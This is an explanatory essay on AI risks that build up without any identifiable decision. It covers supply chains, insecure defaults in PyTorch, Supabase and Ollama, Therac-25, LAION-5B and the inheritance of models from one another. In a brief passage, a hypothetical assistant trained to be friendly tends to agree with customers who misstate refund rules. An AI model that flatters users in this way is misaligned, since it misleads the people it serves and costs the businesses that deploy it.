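# Risks that build up in AI development and deployment without anyone deciding on them

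## What does it mean for a risk to build up without a decision?

Some risks from artificial intelligence (AI) build up without anyone deciding on them. They get into a product through a setting that nobody changed, data that one organisation collected and another reused, or an update to a component that belongs to another company. Each of these may be minor, but together they can make a product much more dangerous than anyone who worked on it intended or knew. Most discussion of AI risk begins instead with something a person or company does, such as a criminal using a chatbot to write fraudulent emails or a company releasing a system that it knows to be unreliable.

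Economists and ecologists described this kind of accumulation decades before it became a topic in AI. But an ordinary AI product has an unusual number of organisations behind it, and it is hard to tell afterwards what each one contributed.

### A customer-service assistant, from data to use

An AI pipeline is the sequence of steps from data collection through training, testing and release to use in a product. An imaginary furniture shop in Denmark wants an assistant on its website to answer questions about deliveries and refunds. The shop employs no AI specialists and buys the assistant from a software firm. That firm rents a hosted model, which a large AI company runs on its own servers and makes available over the internet.

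The AI company starts by collecting text, most of it from the web, and uses it to train a base model, which is a general model trained at large scale with no particular job in mind. Much of the text about refunds comes from American shops, so the model picks up American habits about returns, even though nobody at the company ever discussed them. The company then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further for a purpose, in this case polite conversation. This fine-tuning relies on a reward function, the code or model that scores an AI's attempts during training and so shapes what it learns. The company wanted a pleasant product, so the reward function favours friendly answers. A model trained on it will tend to agree with users, including a customer who has the refund rules wrong.

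The software firm assembles the assistant from some 200 components. Most are dependencies, which are outside components the system needs to work, such as a library, a dataset or the hosted model itself. They come with default settings, which apply unless someone changes them. One default stores every conversation for 90 days. Another gives the assistant access to the whole table of orders, although it needs only one customer's orders. An engineer could change either setting in a minute, but she is busy with the payment system that week and leaves both as they are.

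A hosted model receives a system prompt, a standing text that precedes whatever the customer types. The AI company supplies one, the software firm adds a line about settling complaints quickly, and the shop adds another about being generous to loyal customers. *Position is Power* (2025), a paper on how system prompts bias a model's output, points out that each organisation in such a chain can see only its own contribution. Although nobody wrote an instruction to grant refunds outside the shop's policy, the three texts together may have that effect.

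The software firm tests the assistant on 300 English questions left over from a client in Leeds, although the shop's customers write in Danish. The assistant passes and goes live.

Four months later the AI company puts a newer model behind the same name. The shop has changed nothing, yet its assistant behaves differently. This is dependency drift, a change in a system's behaviour that comes from its dependencies or surroundings rather than from its operator. The newer model can also write its own database queries. This is an emergent capability, an ability that appears as developers scale up or generally improve models, without anyone training for it specifically. The default that opened the whole order table was harmless until then, but now the assistant can query the table, and one morning it tells a customer somebody else's home address.

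The shop's chain is short compared with real ones. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, ran an automated search of public documents, starting from 36 large model developers, and found relationships among about 9,700 companies, public bodies and other actors. They call an organisation upstream of another if it supplies inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and they call the recipient downstream. In one entry, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. The map leaves out private deals and is densest around the big developers. It also records who supplies whom, but not who passes on a fault.

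### What counts as a decision, and four ways to lack one

An identifiable decision is a choice by a person or body that had authority over the matter and considered the risk when choosing. If the shop's manager reads that the assistant stores conversations for 90 days, thinks about what a thief could do with them and signs anyway, she has made an identifiable decision, even if it was reckless. The engineer who left the setting alone did not make one, because although she had the authority, she never thought about the risk.

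Such a decision can be missing for different reasons. Sometimes nobody considers the matter, as happened with the language of the tests. No one at the software firm concluded that Danish was unimportant, because no one raised it.

Sometimes many small choices about other things add up to an outcome that nobody chose. The economist Alfred Kahn named this "the tyranny of small decisions" in 1966. In his example, Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger trains although most inhabitants would have preferred to keep them. They had "decided" against the trains one journey at a time, by taking the car, the bus or the plane. Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied the idea to ecology. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared as hundreds of small tracts were converted, and no one had planned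 it. Odum believed that the public would probably have voted to keep the marshes if anyone had asked. He cites no poll, but his argument doesn't depend on that guess, because nobody with the power to decide whether to keep the marshes as a whole was ever asked to. Similarly, engineers added each of the assistant's 200 components to solve a local problem, without intending to make the whole more fragile.

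A single choice can also create a risk that nobody decided on, when someone makes it for one purpose and doesn't see its effect on something else. The AI company decided to reward friendliness, but it didn't consider that this would lead a Danish furniture shop to pay refunds it doesn't owe.

Lastly, there may be no one with authority over the whole. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of developer, deployer, user and recipient, which in the example are the AI company, the software firm, the shop and its customer. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how others will use it, while the shop knows the use but may not know the weaknesses, often because suppliers keep them confidential. A risk may also arise from how the parts interact "rather than from one member's isolated decision". The paper argues that no single actor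 has the complete picture or controls the chain from end to end. Even a conscientious person anywhere in the chain could not have approved or refused the combination of three system prompts.

Real incidents combine these. The leaked address resulted from a default that nobody considered and a model upgrade that the AI company chose for other reasons, and no one had authority over both.

### How small chances add up

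Suppose each of the assistant's 200 components has a 0.1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. Suppose also that the faults are independent, meaning that a fault in one component makes a fault in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a given component stays sound is 0.999. The chance that all 200 do is 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 0.819. So the chance of at least one serious fault is

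1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.181,

or about 18%. With 20 components it would be 2%, and with 1,000 it would be 63%. To hold the figure for 200 components under 1%, the firm would need each of them to have a fault rate of about 0.005%, twenty times better than it has.

A sensible engineer would approve any one component with a 0.1% chance of failure. But if a shop uses 200 such components and they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 18%. Nobody accepted that combined risk, because nobody was responsible for calculating it.

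This result depends heavily on the assumption that components fail independently, which hides several things, one of which is shared dependencies. Suppose all 200 components rely on a single cloud service and fail only when it does, again with a chance of 0.1%. The chance of any failure falls from 18% to 0.1%, but all 200 components then fail at once. The average number of faults per year is 0.2 in both cases. When components share a dependency, the simple sum therefore overstates how often something breaks and badly understates how much breaks together.

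The same holds across companies. If 1,000 shops each ran a separate assistant with separate components, about 180 would have a serious fault in a year, on scattered days. If all 1,000 rent the same hosted model, a bad update can reach all of them on the same morning. Cen and colleagues warn that such chokepoints can turn a local shock into a system-wide one. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for AI systems that act on a user's behalf, raises the possibility that one faulty update could set off correlated failures in finance or critical infrastructure. It adds that the structural risks of such agents are still mostly theoretical.

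Assuming independence also leaves out interactions, where every component works as designed but the combination fails. Two hundred components form 19,900 pairs. If each pair had a one in 100,000 chance of clashing badly, the pairs would add another 18% chance of failure, bringing the total to about a third. Testing is weak at catching these failures. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) observes that each party usually sees only some of the components, which makes it hard to audit what their interactions produce. Testing the finished application covers the components together, but it shows testers the outcome without showing how it came about.

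Even the count of 200 is a simplification, because it treats the parts of an AI system as separate, each with its own failure rate. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes AI components as closer to the ingredients of a blended soup than to Lego bricks, which keep their shape when snapped together. Once fine-tuning has mixed the effects of the web text, the base model and the reward function, no one can easily say which of them made the assistant too agreeable. The 18% is therefore an illustration of how fast small chances add up, not an estimate for any actual product.

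### Structural risk

The idea that harm can occur without a culprit entered AI risk analysis largely through one short article, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to sorting AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. They argued that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm and suggest a remedy aimed at one agent, either making an engineer more careful or denying a malicious user access. To these categories they proposed adding a structural perspective, which assumes that in many situations the level of risk would barely change if one agent acted differently. Similarly, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the avalanche off.

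Their historical example is the European railway system before 1914. The trains ran as designed, but the interlocking timetables required mobilisation to be fast and all-or-nothing, which on one much-debated interpretation helped cause the First World War.

Structural risk is not the same as risk without a decision, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own main case shows. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car was involved in a fatal crash, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had purposely switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The pressure was structural, but the engineers still made a decision. The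 furniture shop's 90-day storage default is the reverse case. Nobody decided on it, but one engineer could have removed the risk in a minute, so by the avalanche test it isn't structural. A risk can fit both descriptions when many small choices add up, or when no one has authority over the whole.

Later writers have disagreed about whether structural risk is a distinct category. In the forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Jess Whittlestone and a co-author treat it as a perspective that one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse, so they think it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does treat it as a category, covering harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems and that no change to one person's behaviour or to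 one system would have prevented. The company focuses its strategy on misuse and on misalignment, in which an AI knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, partly because structural risks often need a response tailored to each case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides AI risks into overlapping categories of misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. None of these schemes classifies risks by whether anyone decided to take them, and a risk that nobody decided on can fall under almost any of their categories.

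### The decision not to look

An obvious objection is that someone always makes a decision, even if it is only the decision not to look. The engineer could have opened the settings page, and the software firm could have asked what language the customers speak. On this view, saying that nobody chose a risk just excuses the people who could have checked for it.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argues that the word "accident" absolves developers who should have known better (x-risk is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). He adds that some of them almost certainly did know better, and that failing to predict the particular failure is no excuse. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that "structural" sounded to him like a greater excuse. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing,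 he said, whereas nobody seems to be to blame for a structural fault. Krueger conceded that this was a good point.

Philosophers discuss the same problem as culpable ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses what he takes to be a light switch in a gym. The button starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, breaks her arm. John didn't know what the button did, but he had thrown away the staff booklet unread. Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant of the wrong he will later do. Not looking is very often a benighting act, and to that extent the objection is right.

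But if ignorance excuses John for pressing the button, it may also excuse him for discarding the booklet, unless he knew that he ought to read it. If he didn't know, anyone who blames him has to find an even earlier act for which he is to blame. Some philosophers accept this regress and conclude that blame must always trace back to a moment when a person knowingly did wrong, which would excuse most people most of the time. Others reject the argument. Alexander Guerrero holds that a person can be blameworthy for acting while unsure whether the act is permissible. William FitzPatrick thinks it is enough that the person could reasonably have been expected to find out, but failed to because of a vice such as laziness or arrogance.

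The objection combines three questions that can have different answers: whether a choice existed, whether anyone can identify who made it and when, and whether that person had the risk in mind. Even if a choice always exists, in the weak sense that the engineer could have done something else, the same is true of every setting in all 200 components and of many other things. Knowing only that a choice existed therefore doesn't help an investigator decide where to look or the software firm decide what to change.

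Philosophers also disagree about how clearly a person must foresee the risk. Some require that she foresee the very kind of harm that occurred, while others require only that she believe someone might get hurt. The looser standard fits the purpose better here. A manager who cancels the Danish tests to save a week, knowing that such tests catch serious faults, has made an identifiable decision even if she never pictured a leaked address. She decided not to look, so it would be wrong to describe the result as a risk that built up by itself. The case is different for a manager who never learned that there was anything to test, and for people in a chain where each would have seen only their own harmless part if they had looked.

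People can still be to blame for a risk that nobody decided on. In the comments under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, one reader borrows a scale from the law that runs from intent, through known side effects and recklessness, to negligence and finally accident. Negligence covers people who should have known of a risk and didn't, so a person can be negligent without having made any identifiable decision about the risk. Blame is harder to assign when a hundred people were each slightly negligent, or when none was, a difficulty that philosophers call the problem of many hands.

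## How do default settings create risks that nobody chose?

The engineer who built the furniture shop's assistant left two default settings alone because she was busy that week, but people also keep defaults when they have plenty of time. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons. Keeping a default is easier than changing it. People also read a default as a recommendation from whoever set it, and they treat it as something they already have, so switching feels like a loss.

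People filling in a paper form can see a pre-ticked box, but software users often keep a default for the simpler reason that they don't know the setting exists.

### What the organ donation studies found

The best-known evidence on defaults concerns organ donation. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine they had just moved to a new state. Some were told that residents were not donors unless they signed up, and 42% agreed to donate. Others were told that residents were donors unless they opted out, and 82% remained donors. With no default, 79% chose to donate. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so effort can explain little of the gap.

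Johnson and Goldstein found an even larger gap between European countries. In four countries where people had to sign up, between 4% and 28% had done so. In seven where the law presumed consent, between 86% and almost 100% counted as donors.

However, consent on a register doesn't guarantee a transplant. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised actual donations by about 16%, but they were comparing countries that also differ in their hospitals, religions and much else. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, followed five countries before and after they switched to presumed consent: Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. Donations were already rising by about 2.7% a year, and the switch had no detectable effect. The estimate was a 1.7% fall, with a plausible range from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. An earlier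 review, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), reached a more favorable conclusion about presumed consent, but it too treats the default as one factor among many.

The default may have had so little effect on organ donations because a transplant also depends on other people. Relatives can refuse, and a hospital needs trained staff and a way to match donors with patients. Software defaults usually take effect without anyone else acting. A database that is open to the internet by default is exposed from the moment someone creates it until someone checks the setting and changes it.

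### How strong is the effect?

Jachimowicz, Johnson and colleagues pooled 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants in total, that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, which is medium-sized. In the 38 datasets where people made a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 27 percentage points. Results varied widely. Forty-six of the 58 datasets showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and in two, people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default.

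Later work on nudges, a wider group of techniques that steer people without forbidding anything, casts some doubt on the average. Journals tend to publish studies that find an effect, which inflates any average of published results. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in a different and larger collection of studies, and the average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For interventions that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence for any average effect was inconclusive. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average for these interventions was 0.23, and the data favoured a real effect by about three to one.

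That correction has critics too. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the near-zero average depends on assuming that true effects are distributed symmetrically around their mean. Few published studies report negative effects, so a symmetrical model implies that many more went unpublished. Replication Index analysed only the positive results, using a method that doesn't assume symmetry, and estimated an average of 0.37. That estimate answers a narrower question because it excludes nudges that backfired. The statistics blog Data Colada argues that an average over such different interventions is meaningless.

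Maier and colleagues didn't re-analyse the 58 default datasets. Jachimowicz and colleagues' own check for missing studies suggested that, if anything, the missing studies had larger effects, but they warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. Defaults probably change many choices, although the typical effect may be smaller than 27 points. The studies mostly concern people such as patients, savers and shoppers. An engineer may understand a setting better than a shopper understands a form, but may never open the settings page, whereas every participant in these experiments saw the choice.

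### An example with 10,000 deployments

Suppose 10,000 organisations install the same AI tool, and 90% keep whatever default it comes with. The tool has a risky setting, which leads to a serious failure in 2% of deployments, and a safe one, which does so in 0.2%. If the vendor makes the risky setting the default, 9,000 deployments have it and 1,000 switch to the safe one:

9,000 × 0.02 + 1,000 × 0.002 = 180 + 2 = 182 failures.

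If the vendor makes the safe setting the default, the numbers swap:

9,000 × 0.002 + 1,000 × 0.02 = 18 + 20 = 38 failures.

One line in the vendor's code accounts for 144 failures, although each organisation that kept the risky default had only a 2% chance of failure. That number depends on how many organisations keep the default. With the 27-point effect from the meta-analysis, about 63.5% of organisations would have the risky setting if it were the default, and about 134 failures would be expected. If it weren't the default, 36.5% would have it, and about 86 failures would be expected. The default would then account for 48 or 49 failures. If organisations ignored defaults, it would account for none.

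With the safe default, more than half of the remaining failures (20 of 38) happen to the small minority who switched away from it. Rules that require safe defaults would still allow many failures. The calculation also assumes that the people who switch are as careful as everyone else. They could be experts who need the risky setting and take precautions, or people in a hurry who copied a line from a forum.

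### Model files that could run code

PyTorch is a widely used open-source library for building neural networks. Its function for loading saved models reads a general Python format that can restore almost any kind of object, but can also run code hidden in the file. Until version 2.6, in 2025, the function allowed both by default. This suited researchers who reloaded whole models they had saved themselves, but was much less safe for people who downloaded models made by strangers.

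In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki called the old default mode for loading models "inherently unsafe" and pointed to an intern at ByteDance who had attacked large training runs by planting code in saved models. The safe mode, which refuses to run arbitrary functions and accepts only approved types of object, had existed for years as an option. PyTorch began warning users in version 2.4 that the safe mode would become the default, and presented the change as an important security improvement that would break some existing code.

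No register lists the programs that relied on the old default, so nobody can say how many the change affected. Some stopped working, and their users looked for the quickest repair. In *Fix torch checkpoint loading*, ahmetozer27 proposed restoring the old setting in one project and included PyTorch's error message, which warns that the old setting can let a file run arbitrary code and should be used only with trusted files. Another contributor, vviitani-amd, proposed the same repair for fairseq, a Meta toolkit, so that its code would work as before.

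A maintainer who reads that warning and accepts such a repair has made an identifiable decision. But the people who later install the toolkit won't see the warning, because the code no longer triggers it. They get the old behaviour back without knowing that anyone changed it. Restoring the setting may be sensible if the toolkit loads only its own official files, but users can make it load other files too.

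Old versions also keep the old default. onnxruntime's *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints*, a 2026 change to Microsoft's software for running trained models, notes that PyTorch versions 1.10 to 2.5 load files in the unsafe mode by default. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists version 1.13.1 in one release of Debian, a free operating system. The safe default reduced the risk of loading a stranger's file but didn't remove it. The Debian entry also describes a flaw in the safe mode that a malicious file could exploit until version 2.10 fixed it.

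In version 2.11, PyTorch changed another default, this one for loading models directly from online code repositories. Previously, the function printed a warning and continued. Now it prompts the user to confirm before running code from a repository that isn't on a trusted list. PyTorch no longer makes this choice for the user, but a user who confirms every prompt without reading it is not much safer than before.

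### Databases that were open unless someone closed them

Supabase hosts databases for web applications. When a customer created a table in the standard part of a database, Supabase made it reachable over the internet by default. A separate feature, row-level security, controls which rows each visitor can see. If nobody turned it on, a stranger could read the whole table and often change it.

Supabase (2026) explained that it chose this default because automatic access saved work. When the service launched, a person reviewed each change to the database and switched on row-level security along the way. Later, AI agents and app-building platforms began to create tables too, often without the human review that had made the default reasonably safe, but the default stayed the same.

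By the end of 2025, Supabase had turned row-level security on by default, but only for tables that customers created in its own dashboard. For tables created with outside tools, Supabase offered an automatic safeguard that the customer had to set up. Customers who had handed the database to an AI tool were the most likely to need this safeguard, but they were probably also the least likely to know about it.

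Lovable, one such tool, turns a written description into a working web application, which can store its data with Supabase. In March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked at Lovable's rival Replit, found that he could read the user table of one Lovable application. He and a colleague then scanned 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. Palmer reports in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) that 170 of them (10.3%) had at least one inadequately protected connection to a database. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and access keys for other services. The scan covered only home pages, so it may have missed cases. The showcase is also not a random sample, so the 10.3% can't be generalized to all of Lovable's users, who numbered eight million by April 2026 according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*.

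Palmer told Lovable about the wider problem on 21 March. In April the company added a security scanner, but by his account it checked only whether a table had any access rule, so a table with a useless rule would pass.

A similar gap exposed Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in January 2026. Its founder said that AI had built the site from his vision and that he hadn't written any of the code. The security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's Supabase database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database contained 1.5 million access tokens for agents, about 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which held working credentials for other companies' services. Wiz traced the problem to a single configuration setting, but the repair took several rounds over almost three hours because each fix uncovered something else that was open.

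Wiz doesn't establish how the tables came to be unprotected. The AI tool may have created them that way, or someone may have switched the protection off, as Supabase says some developers do with row-level security while they build a prototype. The founder could have made that choice himself, but if he left the setting to the AI, perhaps no one considered it.

On 30 May 2026, Supabase began making new tables unreachable by default in new projects, and it scheduled the same change for existing projects on 30 October. Existing tables keep their old permissions, so applications built under the old default can stay open for as long as they run. Measuring how much the change has helped would require repeating Palmer's scan. Pluto Security, which sells protection against such faults, reports in *CVE-2025–48757* that developers often misapply or override access rules even when a platform turns them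 on by default.

### Servers whose owners changed a safe default

Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer, has a safe default setting. It accepts requests only from the machine it runs on unless the owner changes that setting. Even so, over 293 days, security researchers at SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries that outsiders could reach. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes this exposure as the sum of individual deployment decisions.

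The total overstates how many servers were exposed at once, since 36% of them appeared only once. About 23,000 produced most of the activity. The study also can't show how well the safe default works, because it doesn't count the people who installed Ollama and left it private.

The default setting doesn't explain the exposure, because someone changed it on each of these machines. Some owners may still not have decided to take the risk. A person might open the server to use it from a laptop in the next room and not realise that the whole internet can now use it too, though other owners presumably knew. The researchers couldn't identify the type of network for about a fifth of the servers, which makes it hard to find the owners and ask whether they knew.

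About 48% of the servers advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run code or call other programs. SentinelLABS considers the combination of tools, weak access control and exposure to the internet the most severe risk it found. An AI agent with such tools usually has standing permissions, which stay in force until someone withdraws them. A standing permission works like a default even if somebody once granted it on purpose. The furniture shop's assistant kept its access to the order table because no later task gave anyone a reason to recheck the setting.

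### Has the vendor decided for the user?

One could object that the vendor made a decision behind each of these risks. Somebody at PyTorch wrote the old loading default, and somebody at Supabase chose to expose new tables. The vendor had authority over the setting, knew the product better than its users did, and could have foreseen that most of them would never change it. It could also have made every user choose instead of setting a default.

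This is right about the setting, but an identifiable decision also requires that someone considered the risk. PyTorch's developers had done so by version 2.4 at the latest, when they were already warning people and kept the old default a little longer so that users could adapt. They accepted a known risk for a limited time, which was defensible. Supabase's original choice is harder to classify. The company chose a default for people who checked their tables, and it ended up applying to AI tools that didn't. If nobody expected such tools at the launch, nobody can have weighed that risk.

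Lovable denies that the decision was its own. *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, marks the flaw as disputed. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, gives the company's reason, which is that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application". Supabase likewise says that customers are responsible for the security of their applications. But Palmer believed that many customers had no idea their data was exposed. A customer who accepts a contract can be liable for a database setting he has never heard of.

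Users make this worse if they read a default as a recommendation, because they will assume that the vendor has already thought about the danger. If the vendor's terms make security the customer's job, the vendor may assume that the customer will think about it, in which case neither of them does.

Such a gap can close when somebody reports the problem. Before March 2025, Lovable may not have known how many of its customers' databases were open. Palmer's message gave the company a count and a description of the cause. By his account, Lovable did not tell the affected users in the ten weeks before he published. If the people in charge read the message, they were from then on deciding whether to leave those databases open.

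## What do AI systems inherit from the data and models they are built on?

A component can work safely in one product and cause harm in another that lacks the first product's safeguard. The best-documented case predates modern AI. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, gave six patients massive overdoses. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had adapted the control software from an earlier machine, the Therac-6, and borrowed routines from another, the Therac-20.

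The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. Making X-rays required an electron beam about 100 times stronger, so a turntable moved a target and a filter between the beam and the patient. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing weakened it. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that kept the beam off when something was wrong. The software safety researcher Nancy Leveson recounts in *Medical Devices* that AECL decided not to duplicate all of these safeguards in the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

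In March 1986 an operator of a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, then corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction completed within that time. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that one part of the program then moved the turntable to the new position while another kept the old beam settings. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later. The same fault killed a second patient at the same hospital that spring.

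The Therac-20 had the same bug. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation centre in Chicago, had noticed that the centre's Therac-20 blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using it. After hearing about the Texas accidents, he found that the students' odd ways of editing the settings triggered the fault. The Therac-20's hardware kept the beam off every time, so the bug had only been a nuisance.

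AECL chose to leave out the interlocks, but it doesn't seem to have considered the inherited bug when it did. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded remaining software errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them, yet it put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines. This comes close to a decision not to examine the risk. But no official body ever investigated the accidents, so the evidence of what the engineers discussed comes from lawsuits and letters and is incomplete.

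AECL could have asked what had protected patients when the older machines' software failed, and asked Therac-20 owners about blown fuses. It couldn't have answered either question from a long record of safe use. Leveson and Turner warn against assuming that reused software is safer because it has been used a lot, since safety is a property of the whole system in which the software runs. Engineers still substitute software for hardware safeguards. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written three decades after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

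### A dataset too large to look through

An AI developer who reuses a dataset is in a similar position to AECL, except that the dataset may be too large for anyone to read. LAION-5B was a public list of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each with text from the page where the image appeared. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, compiled it from an archive of web pages up to September 2022. LAION relied on automatic filters because there were too many images for staff to look at.

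One filter used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches an image, and discarded image-text pairs that scored below a threshold. According to Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way*, setting the threshold 0.01 higher would have removed about 937 million pairs, or 16% of the dataset.

The filters also missed illegal material. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images to find matches without viewing them. He also searched for similar images and used classifiers. He found many hundreds of known images and many new candidates, which outside parties then verified. LAION reports the study's count as 1,008 links, or 0.000017% of the dataset.

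LAION had considered the risk before it released the dataset. It built filters against such material in 2021, and 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* reports that LAION's lead engineer had acknowledged that illegal links might remain. LAION therefore made an identifiable decision to publish anyway. Someone who later downloaded a finished image generator and adapted it to draw furniture probably made no such decision, and may never have heard of LAION.

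On 19 December 2023 LAION withdrew the dataset and asked everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. In August 2024 it released a corrected version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION matched the old dataset against more than 16 million fingerprints from two child protection organisations and removed 2,236 links (LAION, 2024). Many of these links were probably dead, so 2,236 is an upper limit on the number of known abuse images that a user could still have reached. LAION could make the comparison because it had computed fingerprints of the dataset's images in 2023 to stop attackers from slipping false images into it.

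LAION also made it possible for people who still hold the old dataset, or something derived from it, to correct their copies. They can compare a copy with the new version and delete any entries missing there. The two versions differ by tens of millions of entries, so the comparison doesn't reveal which ones were illegal. Deleting the entries doesn't change models already trained on the old data.

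One such model was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that the company Runway created with funding from Stability AI. It stayed on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, for eight months after Thiel's report. By one data scientist's count, people downloaded it more than six million times in its last month there. Runway removed it in August 2024 and, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, called this a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained. The model remained available on another site, Civitai, along with hundreds of derivatives. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that Civitai said it did not know what data the model was trained on.

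It isn't clear how much the abuse images changed what these models can produce. An article in IEEE Spectrum argues that models can generate such material because they were trained on examples of it. But the known examples were a tiny part of the dataset, and a model that has learned about children and about adult pornography separately may be able to combine the two. If so, removing the known images wouldn't remove the ability. Removing them would still matter to the victims, whose images no one should be using.

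Developers who used LAION-5B could have worked with a child protection organisation to run the fingerprint check themselves, as the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommends for future datasets. Even a small extract needs such a check. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) gives the example of PLIP, a model for medical images whose developers took 32,000 images from LAION-5B without filtering rigorously for abuse material. The paper says some may have got through but doesn't show that any did. It also points to older datasets, such as the face collection MS-Celeb-1M, whose derivatives stayed online after ethical objections and retractions.

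Someone who starts from a finished model can check less of the data behind it. Stability AI named LAION as a source for early versions of Stable Diffusion. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that for a 2024 version, the company disclosed only "a wide variety of data", including synthetic and filtered public data. The paper suggests that the scrutiny of LAION-5B may have made developers more secretive. If so, it has also made problems in later training data harder for outsiders to find.

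People who never chose to be included in a dataset sometimes have to check it for their own data. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes someone who found images from their own medical records through LAION-5B and asked for them to be removed. A LAION author replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because LAION only linked to them.

### Data cascades

Bad data was causing problems for the systems built on it long before LAION-5B. For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people who were building AI in fields such as health, farming and credit, in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. They called chains of harmful effects that start with a problem in the data and grow as the project continues "data cascades". Of the 53 people, 92% had experienced at least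 one cascade, and about 45% had experienced two or more in a single project.

The cause was often mundane and physical. For example, a drop of oil on a slide could cause a model trained on clean images to classify a sample as cancerous. In other cases, one organisation failed to tell another what its data meant. One medical robotics team lost four months of data because descriptions were missing and collaborators had changed the format without understanding how others used it. Engineers often didn't notice the problem until the system was in use, sometimes years later, because the usual accuracy measures didn't show it.

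The study doesn't show how common data cascades were across the industry, since it relied on a small group's recollections. It also predates today's large language models, whose developers collect far more data and have even less chance of talking to the people who produced it. In most of the projects, though, somebody could have checked the data earlier, for example by visiting a clinic where the slides came from or asking the collectors to explain each column of a table. Sambasivan and colleagues found that employers and journals rewarded work on models much more than work on data, which helps explain why people skipped these checks.

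### Models that descend from other models

Many developers now start from a base model and never see its training data. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. People who upload a fine-tuned or compressed version of another model can name the original, and Laufer and colleagues used these labels to draw family trees. One tree begins with a language model from IBM and contains 146 derivatives over five generations.

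Licences changed between parent and child models in about 15% of the 320,065 links for which both licences were listed. Most of these changes were from restrictive commercial licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, prohibits some uses, including sexually explicit chatbots, and requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass the terms on. When a derivative of a Gemma model lists another licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such restrictions.

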